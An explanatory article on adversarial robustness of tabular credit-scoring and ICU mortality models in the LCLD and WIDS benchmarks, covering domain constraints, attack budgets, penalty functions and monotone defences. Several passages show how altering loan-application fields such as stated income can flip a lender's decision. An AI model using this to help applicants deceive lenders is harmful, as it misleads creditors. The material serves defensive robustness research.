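# Adversarial robustness of credit-scoring and ICU mortality models under domain constraints (the LCLD and WIDS datasets)

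## The two prediction tasks and how robustness is measured

The adversarial robustness of a prediction model is the degree to which its decisions stay correct when somebody alters the input. Most research on it deals with images, where the attacker changes pixels. Lenders and hospitals often use tabular models, whose input is one row of a table with a named feature in each column, such as income, the number of open credit accounts, heart rate, or the lowest blood pressure of the day. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg have attacked tabular models on several tasks built from real records, and two of those tasks, LCLD and WIDS, concern decisions about people. In LCLD the model predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, and in WIDS it predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital.

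Changing one field can reverse a model's decision when a record lies close to the cut-off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lender refuses every application with a predicted chance of default above 50%, and an applicant who states an income of $48,000 is scored at 52%. If the income field held $53,000 and everything else stayed the same, the model might score her at 49%, and she would get the loan even though her ability to repay had not changed. Similarly, suppose a mortality model flags a patient as likely to die, and his lowest systolic blood pressure on his first day in intensive care was 68. If that reading were recorded as 88, because a cuff slipped or somebody mistyped a digit, the model might no longer flag him, and staff who rely on it might check on him less often.

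### Attack, attacker and budget

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines an evasion attack as slightly altering an original input to create an adversarial example, an input that makes the model give a wrong decision. The attack happens at decision time, after training, and does not change the model.

In symbols, let *x* be the original row, *y* its correct class and *h<sub>c</sub>(x)* the score that the model gives to class *c*. The attacker looks for a change *δ* that meets three conditions:

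- argmax<sub>c</sub> *h<sub>c</sub>(x + δ)* ≠ *y*: the class with the highest score is now a wrong one.
- ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*: the altered row lies within a fixed distance of the original, the perturbation budget.
- *x + δ* ⊨ Ω: the altered row satisfies Ω, the set of domain constraints, which are rules that every real record obeys (a day's lowest blood pressure cannot exceed its highest).

The first two conditions are usually enough for images, but the third matters for tables because a row can be very close to a real one and still describe a loan or a patient that cannot exist. Simonetto and colleagues measure distance with the L2 norm, or straight-line distance, and set *ε* to 0.5 in their main experiments.

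How easily an attacker finds such a *δ* depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate which small changes to the features move the score fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores or just yes-or-no decisions. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance the list of features and the type of model but not the weights.

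The Luxembourg group's strongest attack first follows the model's gradients, which requires white-box access, and then tries a search that needs only the model's scores and the list of constraints. A loan applicant has far less access and information. The same group points out that lenders compute some credit-scoring features internally from what the applicant supplies, and that the applicant may not know these features exist. The attack figures on LCLD and WIDS therefore measure what a well-informed attacker can do, and an applicant who knows only that they were refused would very likely do worse.

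### LCLD: loans that Lending Club had already approved

LCLD comes from the records of Lending Club, an American company that arranged personal loans online. Nathan George posted the records in 2018 on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and they are in the public domain. For *Tabular Bench*, a comparison of defences on five datasets, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) turned the records into a prediction task. They kept only loans with a final outcome, either "Fully Paid" or "Charged Off", which means that the lender has written off the debt. That left 1,220,092 loans, of which about 20% were charged off. They split these randomly into about 915,000 loans for training and 305,000 for testing, with the same share of charge-offs in each set. Because the split ignores dates, the test loans come from the same years as the training loans, so test results don't show how well a model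 would predict the outcomes of later loans.

The raw file has 151 columns. The researchers removed those with missing values in more than 30% of the training records and thinned out columns that were redundant (Lending Club's grade and sub-grade) or too detailed (the address). They also removed everything a lender would not yet know when the loan is requested. They report that many of the prepared versions of the data in circulation leak the outcome into the inputs, which makes the prediction trivial. For example, a payment recorded two years into a loan is strong evidence of whether the borrower repaid it. Very high accuracy on Lending Club data is therefore more likely to indicate leakage than a good model.

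The benchmark's overview of its datasets lists 28 remaining features, but its appendix lists 47. One-hot encoding probably explains the difference. It replaces a column of categories, such as the purpose of the loan, with a separate yes/no column for each category. A code sample in the NeurIPS version of *TabularBench*, by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, fits this explanation because it loads the dataset first and applies one-hot encoding afterwards. The file would then have 28 columns and the model's input 47. However, the appendix also counts ten relationship constraints where the overview counts nine, so the two passages may describe different versions of the data.

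A second discrepancy, in wording, can mislead readers. The benchmark's main text describes LCLD as a set of accepted and rejected credit requests, and both papers call the class under attack "rejected loans". But the appendix makes clear that Lending Club approved every loan in the data. In these papers, a "rejected" loan is one that ended in a charge-off and that the model should have predicted as a default.

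LCLD leaves out the applicants whom Lending Club rejected, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Models are therefore trained and tested only on people who had already passed one screening. Some applicants with a poor credit history were approved because something else in their file was strong, so a poor history looks less risky in LCLD than it would among all applicants. A lender that used such a model to screen everyone who applied would also be scoring applicants unlike any in the training data. The first screening presumably removed the most obvious bad risks, so the remaining cases are hard to tell apart, which may be one reason no model does very well on this task.

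Every attack on LCLD starts from the record of a borrower who failed to repay a loan. The data has no records of refused applicants, so the attacks can't test the case that a lender probably worries about most, in which a refused applicant edits the form and tries again. It isn't clear which way this biases the robustness results. Refused applicants may be further from the cut-off and need larger changes to cross it. But they may also be in a region where the model saw few training records and its scores are erratic, so a small change could be enough.

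### WIDS: the first day in intensive care

Lee, Raffa and colleagues (2020) released the intensive-care data for the *WiDS (Women in Data Science) Datathon 2020*, a public competition that drew 951 teams. Entrants received data from the first 24 hours of care for 91,713 intensive-care stays with known outcomes, and had to predict the withheld outcomes of another 39,308. The benchmark uses the 91,713 labelled stays. The label, *hospital_death*, is 1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient survived, and 8.6% of the stays, about 7,900, ended in death. In the benchmark's version, each stay has 186 features, including demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. Many measurements are recorded as the lowest and highest values over a period.

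Simonetto and colleagues suggest using such a model for triage. It is poorly timed for deciding whom to admit, if that is what triage means, because the features describe a day the patient has already spent in the unit. The prediction can still help staff decide how closely to watch a patient, or help a hospital compare its death rate with the rate expected given the severity of its cases.

The WIDS data come from the GOSSIS consortium, whose *Global Open Source Severity of Illness Score* is a formula for predicting death in hospital. The consortium has members in Argentina, Australia, New Zealand, Brazil, the United States and several South Asian countries. Lee and colleagues present the competition data as part of this international effort and mention more than 200 hospitals in the United States. However, the WIDS patients may all be American. WIDS contains 131,021 labelled and unlabelled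 stays in total. The American part of the data behind the first GOSSIS score, which Raffa, Johnson and colleagues (2022) released separately as *GOSSIS-1-eICU*, covers 131,051 patients at 204 hospitals, discharged in 2014 and 2015. The totals differ by only 30, so these are probably the same patients after a little cleaning. Neither release confirms this, but anyone who wants to apply WIDS results outside the United States has reason to be cautious about the international label.

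If the two sets match, WIDS also has the same exclusions as the larger study, which left out patients under 16, stays shorter than six hours and anyone with an earlier stay in intensive care.

Anyone can download the LCLD loan records, but WIDS is hosted on PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data that lists it as restricted. Users must sign a data use agreement under the PhysioNet Restricted Health Data License.

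### The models and their performance without an attack

The benchmark tests five neural networks designed for tables:

- **TabTransformer** uses self-attention, the mechanism behind language models, to represent each category in the light of the other categories in the row.
- **TabNet** works through a series of small sub-networks and chooses at each step which features to look at next.
- **RLN** (Regularization Learning Networks) learns how strongly to hold back its own weights, which leaves a sparse network with few active connections.
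- **STG** (Stochastic Gates) puts a random gate on each feature during training and learns which gates to leave open.
- **VIME** (Value Imputation and Mask Estimation) first learns the structure of the table without labels, by spotting and filling in values that the training procedure has hidden, and only then learns to predict the outcome.

Simonetto and colleagues also trained XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and has long been a standard choice for tabular data. They compare the six models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. On LCLD, the AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly drawn defaulter than to a randomly drawn borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table also includes recall, the share of defaults or deaths that the model flags, and precision, the share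 of its flags that are right. The benchmark reports recall and precision only for the neural networks.

| Model | LCLD AUC | LCLD recall | LCLD precision | WIDS AUC | WIDS recall | WIDS precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.723 | – | – | 0.887 | – | – |
| TabNet | 0.722 | 0.668 | 0.326 | 0.870 | 0.796 | 0.259 |
| RLN | 0.719 | 0.685 | 0.318 | 0.869 | 0.774 | 0.274 |
| TabTransformer | 0.717 | 0.699 | 0.314 | 0.874 | 0.755 | 0.287 |
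| VIME | 0.714 | 0.671 | 0.318 | 0.865 | 0.721 | 0.298 |
| STG | 0.709 | 0.660 | 0.317 | 0.866 | 0.776 | 0.260 |

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the neural networks are on par with XGBoost. That is fair for LCLD, where TabNet is only 0.001 behind, but on WIDS all five networks trail by a small margin of 0.013 to 0.022. For comparison, the first GOSSIS score reached an AUC of 0.904 on its American patients, and APACHE-IVa, an established severity score, reached 0.869. The test patients differ, so the comparison is rough, but it puts the neural networks at about the level of APACHE-IVa. The benchmark measures robustness only for the neural networks, so it has no robustness figures for XGBoost, the best performer on both tasks.

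### What "accuracy" counts

The benchmark's attack tables report each model's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy before any attack, on the critical class alone. On LCLD this class is the loans that ended in default, and TabTransformer's clean accuracy is 69.5%, compared with 63.3% on all loans. Accuracy on a single class is the same as recall for that class, which the detailed results put at 0.699 for TabTransformer. The other models' clean accuracy also matches their recall to within about half a percentage point, and the small differences may come from running the attacks on a sample of the test set. On WIDS the critical class is the patients who died, and TabTransformer's clean accuracy of 75.5% equals its recall of 0.755.

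About 61,000 of the 305,000 LCLD test loans ended in default. TabTransformer has a recall of 0.699, so it correctly flags about 42,600 of these. Its precision is 0.314, so it also flags about 93,000 loans that the borrowers repaid. A lender that refused every flagged loan would turn down about 136,000, or 45% of a pool that had already been approved. On WIDS, about 90 of every 1,000 test patients die. The same architecture flags 68 of them, along with about 170 patients who survive.

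A lender can choose a different cut-off between approving and refusing a loan. A higher cut-off would refuse fewer good borrowers but miss more defaults. Moving the cut-off also changes which records are easy to attack, because a record just above it needs only a small change to cross it. The clean and robust accuracies in the benchmark apply to one cut-off per model.

Overall accuracy would be no better as the main measure. A model that never flags a loan classifies 79.9% of the LCLD test set correctly, well above TabTransformer's accuracy, and a model that predicts survival for every WIDS patient reaches 91%. Simonetto and colleagues tuned their models for AUC partly because it doesn't depend on the cut-off or on how rare the critical class is.

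Robust accuracy is also measured on the critical class. The researchers attack only the records that the model classifies correctly, because the others already count as errors. If the attack finds a valid altered record within the budget and the model approves the loan, the record counts as misclassified. If the altered record breaks a domain constraint, the researchers discard it and count the original as correctly classified. Suppose a model flags 700 of 1,000 defaulting loans, and the attack finds valid alterations that get 400 of them approved. Clean accuracy is then 70% and robust accuracy is 30%.

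This measure is an upper limit on robustness, because an attack can miss valid adversarial examples that exist, and a better attack could lower the figure. It also covers errors in only one direction, from "will default" to "will repay" and from "will die" to "will survive". It does not measure how easily an altered record could cause a lender to refuse a sound borrower or set off a false alarm about a recovering patient.

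A useless model can also have high robust accuracy, so the figure means little without the same model's precision. One TabNet in the benchmark, trained on a mixture of real, synthetic and attacked loans, flags every loan in the test set. Its clean accuracy is 100%, and so is its robust accuracy, because it flags the attacked loans too. Its precision is 0.201, which is the share of defaults in the test data.

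## Which altered records could exist: the domain constraints

Suppose Lending Club makes a three-year loan of $10,000 at 12% a year, which the borrower repays in monthly instalments of $332.14. An attacker lowers the amount in the loan's row to $9,000 and leaves the interest rate, term and instalment unchanged. The model may now predict that the borrower will repay. But the instalment on a $9,000 loan with those terms would be $298.93, so the row describes a loan that can't exist, and nobody could use it to fool a lender.

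Attacks designed for images often produce rows like this. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, ran a standard gradient attack on a neural network trained on LCLD. The attack reversed the model's decision on about a fifth of the loans, but none of the altered rows satisfied all the domain constraints. A tester who didn't check the constraints would have called the model weak because of loans that no applicant could request.

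### Real objects and their rows

The 2021 framework distinguishes a real object from the row that describes it. The object, *z*, is a loan application or a stay in intensive care. A feature mapping, *φ*, turns it into a row of *d* numbers by copying figures from the form, encoding categories and calculating ratios. Every real object produces a row, but most possible rows don't correspond to a real object.

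Two of the conditions for an evasion attack, the budget *ε* and the constraint set Ω, together define the changes open to an attacker who starts from row *x*:

Δ(*x*) = {*δ* ∈ ℝ<sup>*d*</sup> : ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* and *x* + *δ* ⊨ Ω}

The set of possible altered records differs from one original record to the next. If nothing else changes, the number of open credit accounts can rise by three for a borrower with 8 open accounts out of 15, but not for one with 8 out of 9.

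Every real loan satisfies the rules that define Ω, but a row that satisfies them may still describe an impossible loan if it breaks a rule that nobody has written down.

Researchers can avoid this gap by altering the object instead of the row. For example, some attacks on malware detectors edit the program file and then extract its features, so every row belongs to a real file. Simonetto and colleagues point out that such attacks guarantee possible examples but need domain-specific edits and more computation. To do the same for credit, a researcher would have to pass altered applications through the lender's software. Outsiders who work from a public table can't do that, so they alter rows and rely on written rules.

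### Four types of rule

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules into four types: immutability, bounds, feature type and relations between features.

Immutability rules list the features that the attacker can't change. For LCLD, the researchers fix 19 features on the grounds that Lending Club controls them. They don't name the 19, but the interest rate is presumably among them, because the lender sets it. The systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives two other reasons to fix a feature. The feature may be naturally unchangeable, like blood group, or changing it may cost the attacker too much.

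Whether a feature is immutable depends on who or what alters the record. A patient can't change his age, but a clerk can mistype it. A test of deliberate attacks by patients can reasonably hold age fixed, while a test of resistance to data-entry errors should let it vary.

Bounds give the lowest and highest values a feature may take. LCLD has 94 of them, two for each of its 47 columns. The researchers took them from the most extreme values in the training data. This method is quick and needs no expert, but it defines "possible" by the values in one sample. An applicant who earns more than anyone in the training data would count as impossible, while an income mistyped with an extra zero could set the upper bound for every attack.

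Type rules specify whether each feature is a whole number, a continuous value or a category. The number of open accounts, for example, must be a whole number. A one-hot encoded category must have a 1 in exactly one of its columns and 0 in the others. A gradient attack treats these columns as ordinary numbers, so it may produce a loan whose purpose is 0.6 "car" and 0.4 "medical".

Relations link several features. For example, the instalment formula links the monthly payment to the loan amount, rate and term. Relations take the most work, because somebody who understands the columns usually has to write each one.

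### A grammar for the rules

To let the same attack run on loans, patients or network traffic, Simonetto and colleagues defined a small language in which a user can write the rules of any table:

*ω* := *ω*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *ω*<sub>2</sub> | *ω*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *ω*<sub>2</sub> | *ψ*<sub>1</sub> ⪰ *ψ*<sub>2</sub> | *f* ∈ {*ψ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *ψ<sub>k</sub>*}

*ψ* := *c* | *f* | *ψ*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *ψ*<sub>2</sub> | *x<sub>i</sub>*

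The vertical bars separate alternatives. The letter *ω* stands for a rule and *ψ* for a numeric expression. An expression can be a constant *c*, the current value of a feature *f*, the value *x<sub>i</sub>* that a feature had in the original record, or two expressions joined by ⊕, which stands for any of +, −, × and ÷. A rule can compare two expressions (⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >) or restrict a feature to a set of values. "And" (∧) and "or" (∨) join rules into longer ones.

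Because the grammar can refer to a feature's original value, it can express immutability as an ordinary rule, *f* = *x<sub>i</sub>*. The rule *f* ≥ *x<sub>i</sub>* instead allows a feature to rise but not fall.

The grammar has no "if … then", but "or" can replace it. For example, one rule for a dataset of phishing links is that an address containing "http" must also contain a slash. In the grammar, this becomes "the count of 'http' is at most zero, or the count of slashes is above zero".

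The instalment formula is harder to express because it raises a number to the power of the loan's term, and the grammar has no operator for powers. Lending Club's loans had terms of 36 or 60 months, so one solution is to write the formula once for each term, with the power written out as repeated multiplication, and join the two versions with "or".

### How a rule becomes a penalty

A yes-or-no check is enough to reject invalid rows after an attack, but steering the attack towards valid rows also requires a measure of how badly a row breaks each rule. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate every rule into a numerical penalty that is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows as the row moves away from satisfying it.

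| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| *ψ*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *ψ*<sub>2</sub> | max(0, *ψ*<sub>1</sub> − *ψ*<sub>2</sub>) |
| *ψ*<sub>1</sub> < *ψ*<sub>2</sub> | max(0, *ψ*<sub>1</sub> − *ψ*<sub>2</sub> + *τ*), where *τ* is a tiny positive number |
| *ψ*<sub>1</sub> = *ψ*<sub>2</sub> | the absolute difference between *ψ*<sub>1</sub> and *ψ*<sub>2</sub> |
| *ψ* ∈ {*ψ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *ψ<sub>k</sub>*} | the absolute difference between *ψ* and the nearest value in the set |
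| *ω*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *ω*<sub>2</sub> | the sum of the two penalties |
| *ω*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *ω*<sub>2</sub> | the smaller of the two penalties |

The tiny *τ* makes a strict inequality fail when the two sides are equal. The table has no entry for ≠, but the other entries can express it as "less than, or greater than". A row's total is the sum of its penalties across all the rules, and the row is valid when that total is zero. The group's attacks look for rows that fool the model and lower this total.

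The instalment rule gives a penalty that is easy to compute by hand. With loan amount *L*, monthly interest rate *R*, term *T* in months and instalment *I*, the rule is

*I* = *L* × *R*(1 + *R*)<sup>*T*</sup> / ((1 + *R*)<sup>*T*</sup> − 1)

The rate has to be monthly, so 12% a year becomes 0.01. Using the annual rate of 0.12 would give an instalment of more than $1,200. For the loan of $10,000 over 36 months, 1.01<sup>36</sup> is 1.43077, and the instalment is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.43077 / 0.43077 = $332.14. This matches the instalment in the row, so the penalty is zero. If the attacker cuts the amount to $9,000, the formula gives $298.93 but the instalment in the row is still $332.14, so the penalty is the difference, 33.21.

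Even the original loan fails a strict equality check. The formula gives $332.1431, but a lender bills in whole cents, which leaves a penalty of about 0.003. An equality check therefore needs a small tolerance, or it will reject real loans because of rounding.

An attacker can make the $9,000 row valid again by setting the instalment to $298.93 or by raising the interest rate to about 19.5%, at which $9,000 over 36 months costs $332.14 a month. Shortening the term doesn't work because, at 12%, payments of $332.14 would clear the debt in 31.8 months, a term Lending Club didn't offer.

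Simonetto and colleagues automate the simplest of these corrections with a "repair operator". Wherever a rule sets one feature equal to an expression, the operator computes the expression from the rest of the row and overwrites the feature with the result.

### The LCLD relations

Simonetto and colleagues count ten relations for LCLD, three linear and seven non-linear. The 2021 paper gives only the instalment formula in full. The documentation of TabularBench, the benchmark's software library, uses a second rule to show how to write one in code: the number of open accounts may not exceed the total number of accounts.

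The meanings of the columns suggest three more constraints. A bankruptcy is one kind of public record, so a borrower can't have more bankruptcies than public records. The loan term must be 36 or 60 months. If the lender's software adds a ratio, such as the loan amount divided by annual income, that ratio must agree with the two figures used to compute it. Ratios would also explain why as many as seven of the ten relations are non-linear, since dividing one feature by another makes a rule non-linear. These three constraints are inferences, and the exact list would need to be checked in the code.

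| Rule | Example of a row that breaks it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Instalment agrees with amount, rate and term | $9,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, instalment $332.14 | 33.21 |
| Open accounts ≤ total accounts | 12 open, 10 in total | 2 |
| Bankruptcies ≤ public records | 1 bankruptcy, no public records | 1 |
| Term is 36 or 60 months | 48 months | 12 |
| Loan-to-income ratio = loan ÷ income | $10,000 loan, income raised from $40,000 to $50,000, ratio left at 0.25 | 0.05 |

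The penalties in the table are in raw units, so adding them up gives some violations far more weight than others. The stale ratio invalidates the row just as the wrong instalment does, but its penalty is more than 600 times smaller, so an attack that tries to reduce the total would do almost nothing to correct the ratio. The framework assumes that every feature runs from 0 to 1, which reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it.

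A list of mutable features can overstate the attacker's freedom, because relations and immutability rules can together rule out changes that neither forbids alone. If the interest rate and the instalment are both immutable because Lending Club controls them, the formula also fixes the loan amount for any given term, even if the amount is listed as mutable. For the loan in the example, the only other valid combination is about $14,931 over 60 months.

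### The WIDS relations

For WIDS, Simonetto and colleagues count 30 relations, all linear, and again list them only in the code. One is that a measurement's lowest value may not exceed its highest. Suppose the patient whose lowest systolic blood pressure was 68 had a highest reading of 118. An attack could raise the lowest reading to 88 and the row would still be valid, but raising it to 125 without changing the highest would make the row impossible, with a penalty of 125 − 118 = 7.

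Where the table holds readings for both the first hour and the first day, a second rule follows, because the first hour is part of the first day:

first-day lowest ≤ first-hour lowest ≤ first-hour highest ≤ first-day highest

If a nurse recorded a heart rate of 130 in the first hour, the highest heart rate of the first day can't be 115.

An experiment in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* is consistent with the WIDS relations being inequalities of this sort. The researchers turned off the attack's repair operator, which only acts on rules of the form "this feature equals that expression". This weakened the attack against all five models on LCLD, but the results on WIDS stayed within the margin of error, as one would expect if WIDS has no equality rules to repair.

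Thirty rules can constrain only some of the table's 186 features. They could either pair the lowest and highest values of thirty measurements or link all four readings of ten measurements, since the chain above contains three inequalities.

Linear rules also make it easier for an attack to move between permitted rows than non-linear rules do. If two rows satisfy a set of linear inequalities, every row on the straight line between them does too, so a gradient attack can take many small steps without leaving the permitted region. This is harder in LCLD, because halfway between a 36-month loan and a 60-month loan is a 48-month loan, which Lending Club didn't make.

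### Where hand-written rules go wrong

A missing rule lets impossible records through. Diastolic blood pressure, the pressure between heartbeats, is always below systolic pressure at the same moment. It follows that a patient's lowest diastolic reading of the day should be below his lowest systolic reading. If the 30 WIDS relations only compare each measurement with itself, a row with a lowest diastolic pressure of 80 and a lowest systolic pressure of 60 passes every check, although no heart could produce it. (Real records might occasionally break this rule as well, for example when staff take one of the two readings with a faulty cuff, so even a law of physiology needs care when it becomes a rule about data.)

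Other records are possible in principle but still absurd. If a patient's temperature ranges from 32°C to 41°C within a day while his heart rate stays between 70 and 72, the record breaks no rule about minima and maxima. A doctor would assume a thermometer had failed or somebody had mixed up two patients. No list of simple relations will catch every such record, because the values are rare in combination but don't contradict each other.

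Experts can also easily write down a rule that is wrong. The 2021 paper's example of a domain constraint is that the total credit amount must equal the monthly payment times the number of months. For the $10,000 loan, the payments add up to $11,957. Unless "total credit amount" includes the interest, the rule holds only for interest-free loans, so nearly every real loan breaks it, and it contradicts the instalment formula that the same paper gives later. Nothing suggests that the researchers used the rule in their experiments.

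By definition every real record satisfies Ω, so a researcher can easily catch errors of this sort by checking the original data against the rules and examining any rule that a record breaks. The interest-free rule would fail this check at once. A researcher can't find missing rules this way, because real records satisfy those too. To find them, an expert in lending or medicine has to look at the altered records and pick out the ones that make no sense.

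The interest rate in LCLD is a harder case because the lender sets it partly by judging the applicant's risk, and income is part of that judgement. Suppose an attack raises the stated income from $48,000 to $60,000 but holds the rate fixed, since the applicant doesn't control it. In practice, the lender would see the higher income before setting the rate and might well offer a lower rate. That would also lower the instalment, and both the rate and the instalment are inputs to the model. The altered row therefore combines the new income with a rate based on the old one. It satisfies every stated rule, but the lender's software might never produce it.

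The missing relation is Lending Club's pricing formula, which nobody outside the company could have written. Its absence probably makes the attack look weaker than a real lie about income would be, since the lie would also lower the interest rate. A lower rate is generally a sign of a safer borrower and should push the score further in the applicant's favour. The immutability rule correctly identifies the fields the applicant can't edit, but some of those fields can still change in response to what she enters. The same problem arises in intensive care when an attack alters a patient's readings but freezes a severity score that hospital software calculates from them. The hospital's system would not have produced the resulting row.

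When a rule is missing, impossible records count as successful attacks, and measured robust accuracy is too low. A rule that is too strict, such as a bound taken from a limited sample, excludes records that could exist and makes robust accuracy look too high. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on robustness only under the rules as written. It could be too high or too low for real applicants or real recording errors.

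### How other studies handle feasibility

Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four academic databases in early 2025, followed citations, and ended with 53 studies that propose new attacks on tabular models. They recorded which practical questions each study addressed in its attack or evaluation.

| What the study takes into account | Studies (of 53) |
|---|---|
| Success at fooling the model | 53 |
| Whether altered records are feasible, in any form | 44 |
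| Types, bounds and encodings | 38 |
| Immutable features | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| All three kinds of feasibility rule | 13 |
| Whether an altered record looks plausible to an expert | 11 |
| Whether an altered record keeps its original meaning | 6 |

The figure of 44 studies that address feasibility overstates how thoroughly the field does so. A study can count simply by keeping values within their recorded range, which would not have ruled out the $9,000 loan with the wrong instalment. Nearly half of the studies enforce no relations, and only a quarter combine relations with types, bounds and immutability, as the LCLD and WIDS experiments do. Four of the review's five authors also worked on those experiments, so the review's standard for a careful study is close to their own. The counts are still useful because they are based on what each study did, and anyone can check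 them.

Nineteen of the studies enforce relations with explicit rules. In 14 of these, researchers wrote the rules by hand from domain knowledge. In the other five, software extracted them from the data by looking for correlations or logical patterns that always hold. Automatic extraction can find relations that an expert would overlook, but it has the same weakness as bounds taken from the training data. A pattern may hold throughout a sample by chance, and the attack will then avoid records that are possible. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that explicit rules give strong guarantees when correct and complete, but warn that incomplete or badly specified rules can admit invalid records or narrow the range of attacks too much.

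Thirteen studies take an implicit approach, usually by training a generative model on real records in the hope that its output will have the same structure. (Some studies use both approaches, so the counts overlap.) The output often breaks the rules. The review cites work by Stoian and colleagues in which up to 99% of the records from such generators broke at least one. A generator learns which values tend to occur together, but that isn't enough to satisfy a rule like the instalment formula, which has to hold to the cent.

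Researchers also disagree about whether an altered record must keep its meaning. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so if the model changes its answer, the new answer is wrong. Changing a value in a patient's record, however, can change the correct answer. If the lowest blood pressure of a patient who died had been 88 instead of 68, he might have been in less danger, and a model that predicted survival might have been right. Robust accuracy still counts that prediction as an error, because the altered record keeps the original label of death.

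Kireev and colleagues, whose argument Dyrmishi and colleagues summarise, think that the requirement doesn't suit tabular data at all. They consider an attack a genuine threat whenever the attacker gets what he wants with a record he can actually submit, even if the correct answer for that record has changed. This is persuasive for an applicant who invents an income, since her chance of repaying stays the same, but less so for one who really does pay off a credit card before applying. The two may submit identical rows, so constraints on the row alone can't distinguish them.

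## Rules about direction: monotone models and features that move one way

Some features can change in only one direction. A borrower's total number of missed payments, for example, can rise but can't fall. A list of mutable and immutable features can't express this, because it treats every feature as either fixed or free to move both ways. Lenders and researchers therefore also use rules about direction. They use the word "monotonicity" both for rules that a model's output may only rise, or only fall, as a feature increases, and for rules that a feature itself may change in only one direction.

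Rules about direction can limit either the attacker or the model. A one-way feature is one that the attacker can change in only one direction. For example, an applicant can't remove a past bankruptcy or lengthen her account history overnight, but she can go bankrupt again, and closing her oldest account may shorten the history. In a monotone model, the score can move in only one direction when a given feature rises and all the others stay fixed. More missed payments, for instance, must never improve an applicant's score.

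A model can be monotone in a feature that moves both ways, and a feature can move only one way even if the model is not monotone in it. Nobody can erase a bankruptcy, whatever model the lender uses, but an ordinary neural network may still score some applicants better with two bankruptcies than with one. A lender can build a model in which higher income never raises the predicted risk, but an applicant can still write any income on the form.

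### Direction in the LCLD and WIDS rules

Neither the LCLD nor the WIDS constraint set appears to contain a rule of either kind. The feature descriptions on TabularBench's *Datasets* page have no field for direction. A researcher could write a one-way rule in the constraint grammar, but the published descriptions of LCLD and WIDS include none. Simonetto and colleagues do describe one for CTU-13, a network traffic dataset used to detect hijacked computers, where the attacker can't reduce the number of connections.

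The constraint sets only describe rows of data, so they don't limit the model either. None of the five neural networks in the benchmark is guaranteed to be monotone in any feature.

The lack of one-way rules could make LCLD models look less robust than they are. The 19 immutable features are those that Lending Club controls, and a borrower's bankruptcies are in public records, so the bankruptcy count may well be mutable. If it is, an attack can lower the count from one to zero and still satisfy "bankruptcies ≤ public records". The benchmark would count this as a successful attack, although an applicant could do it only by forging or suppressing the record.

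One-way rules would be easy to add to the gradient attacks in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), which keep immutable features fixed by zeroing their part of each step. For a one-way feature, the attack could allow the step and then reset the feature to its original value whenever it had moved the wrong way.

### An attacker who can only raise the risk

An attacker who can only move features in the risky direction can't turn a refusal into an approval if the model is monotone in those features. Let *s(x)* be the predicted risk for row *x*, and suppose the lender refuses every applicant whose risk is at or above a cut-off *t*. Suppose also that *s* never falls when a feature in some set *A* rises, and that the only change the attacker can make is to raise features in *A*.

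1. The attacker turns row *x* into row *x′* by raising *k* features in *A*.
2. Make the same changes one feature at a time. This gives a chain of rows from *x*<sub>0</sub> = *x* to *x<sub>k</sub>* = *x′*.
3. Each step raises one feature in *A* and leaves the others fixed, so *s(x<sub>j</sub>)* ≥ *s(x<sub>j−1</sub>)*.
4. Joining the steps gives *s(x′)* ≥ *s(x)*.
5. The lender refused *x*, so *s(x)* ≥ *t*. It follows that *s(x′)* ≥ *t*, and the lender refuses *x′* as well.

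The proof also covers features for which a higher value means lower risk and the attacker can only lower the value, such as the length of an account history. Reversing the sign of such a feature puts it in *A*.

The proof doesn't depend on the perturbation budget, so the result holds for changes of any size, even against an attacker who has the model's weights. Simonetto and colleagues test only defences based on adversarial training (training on attacked records) because, they say, all others fail once the attacker knows about them and adapts. That claim is too broad for one-way features, since knowing that a model is monotone doesn't help an attacker.

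However, this holds only if the model is monotone on every row, including impossible ones, because intermediate rows in the chain may break a domain constraint. The attacker must also be unable to change any other feature directly. If the lender's software calculates another feature from the one being raised, any change in that feature must also be in the risky direction.

Researchers on malware detection used this argument before the LCLD and WIDS experiments. An attacker can easily add harmless content to a malicious program, but removing content may stop it working. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) therefore built a detector whose malware score can't fall when a program gains features. They trained and tested it on more than a million programs. It caught 62% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a drop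 of about 13% from an ordinary classifier that could use any feature. They accept that drop in exchange for a detector that nobody can evade by adding content.

### An attacker who can move features both ways

Most applicants can change some features in the direction that helps them, for example by paying off a card. If the attacker can move each feature *i* anywhere between a lower limit *l<sub>i</sub>* and an upper limit *u<sub>i</sub>*, the rows within reach form a box. An immutable feature has equal limits, and a one-way feature has its original value as one of its limits.

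In general, finding the lowest risk in a box is hard. A box with 28 adjustable features has more than 268 million corners, and the lowest risk may not be at a corner at all. For a model that is monotone in every adjustable feature, it takes one evaluation:

1. Build the row *c* by setting every feature that raises the risk to its lower limit and every feature that reduces it to its upper limit.
2. Take any other row *x′* in the box and change it into *c* one feature at a time.
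3. Each step moves a feature in the safe direction, so the predicted risk never rises.
4. Therefore *s(c)* ≤ *s(x′)* for every row in the box.

If the lender would refuse *c*, it would refuse every row in the box. If it would approve *c* and *c* is a possible record, *c* is a successful attack.

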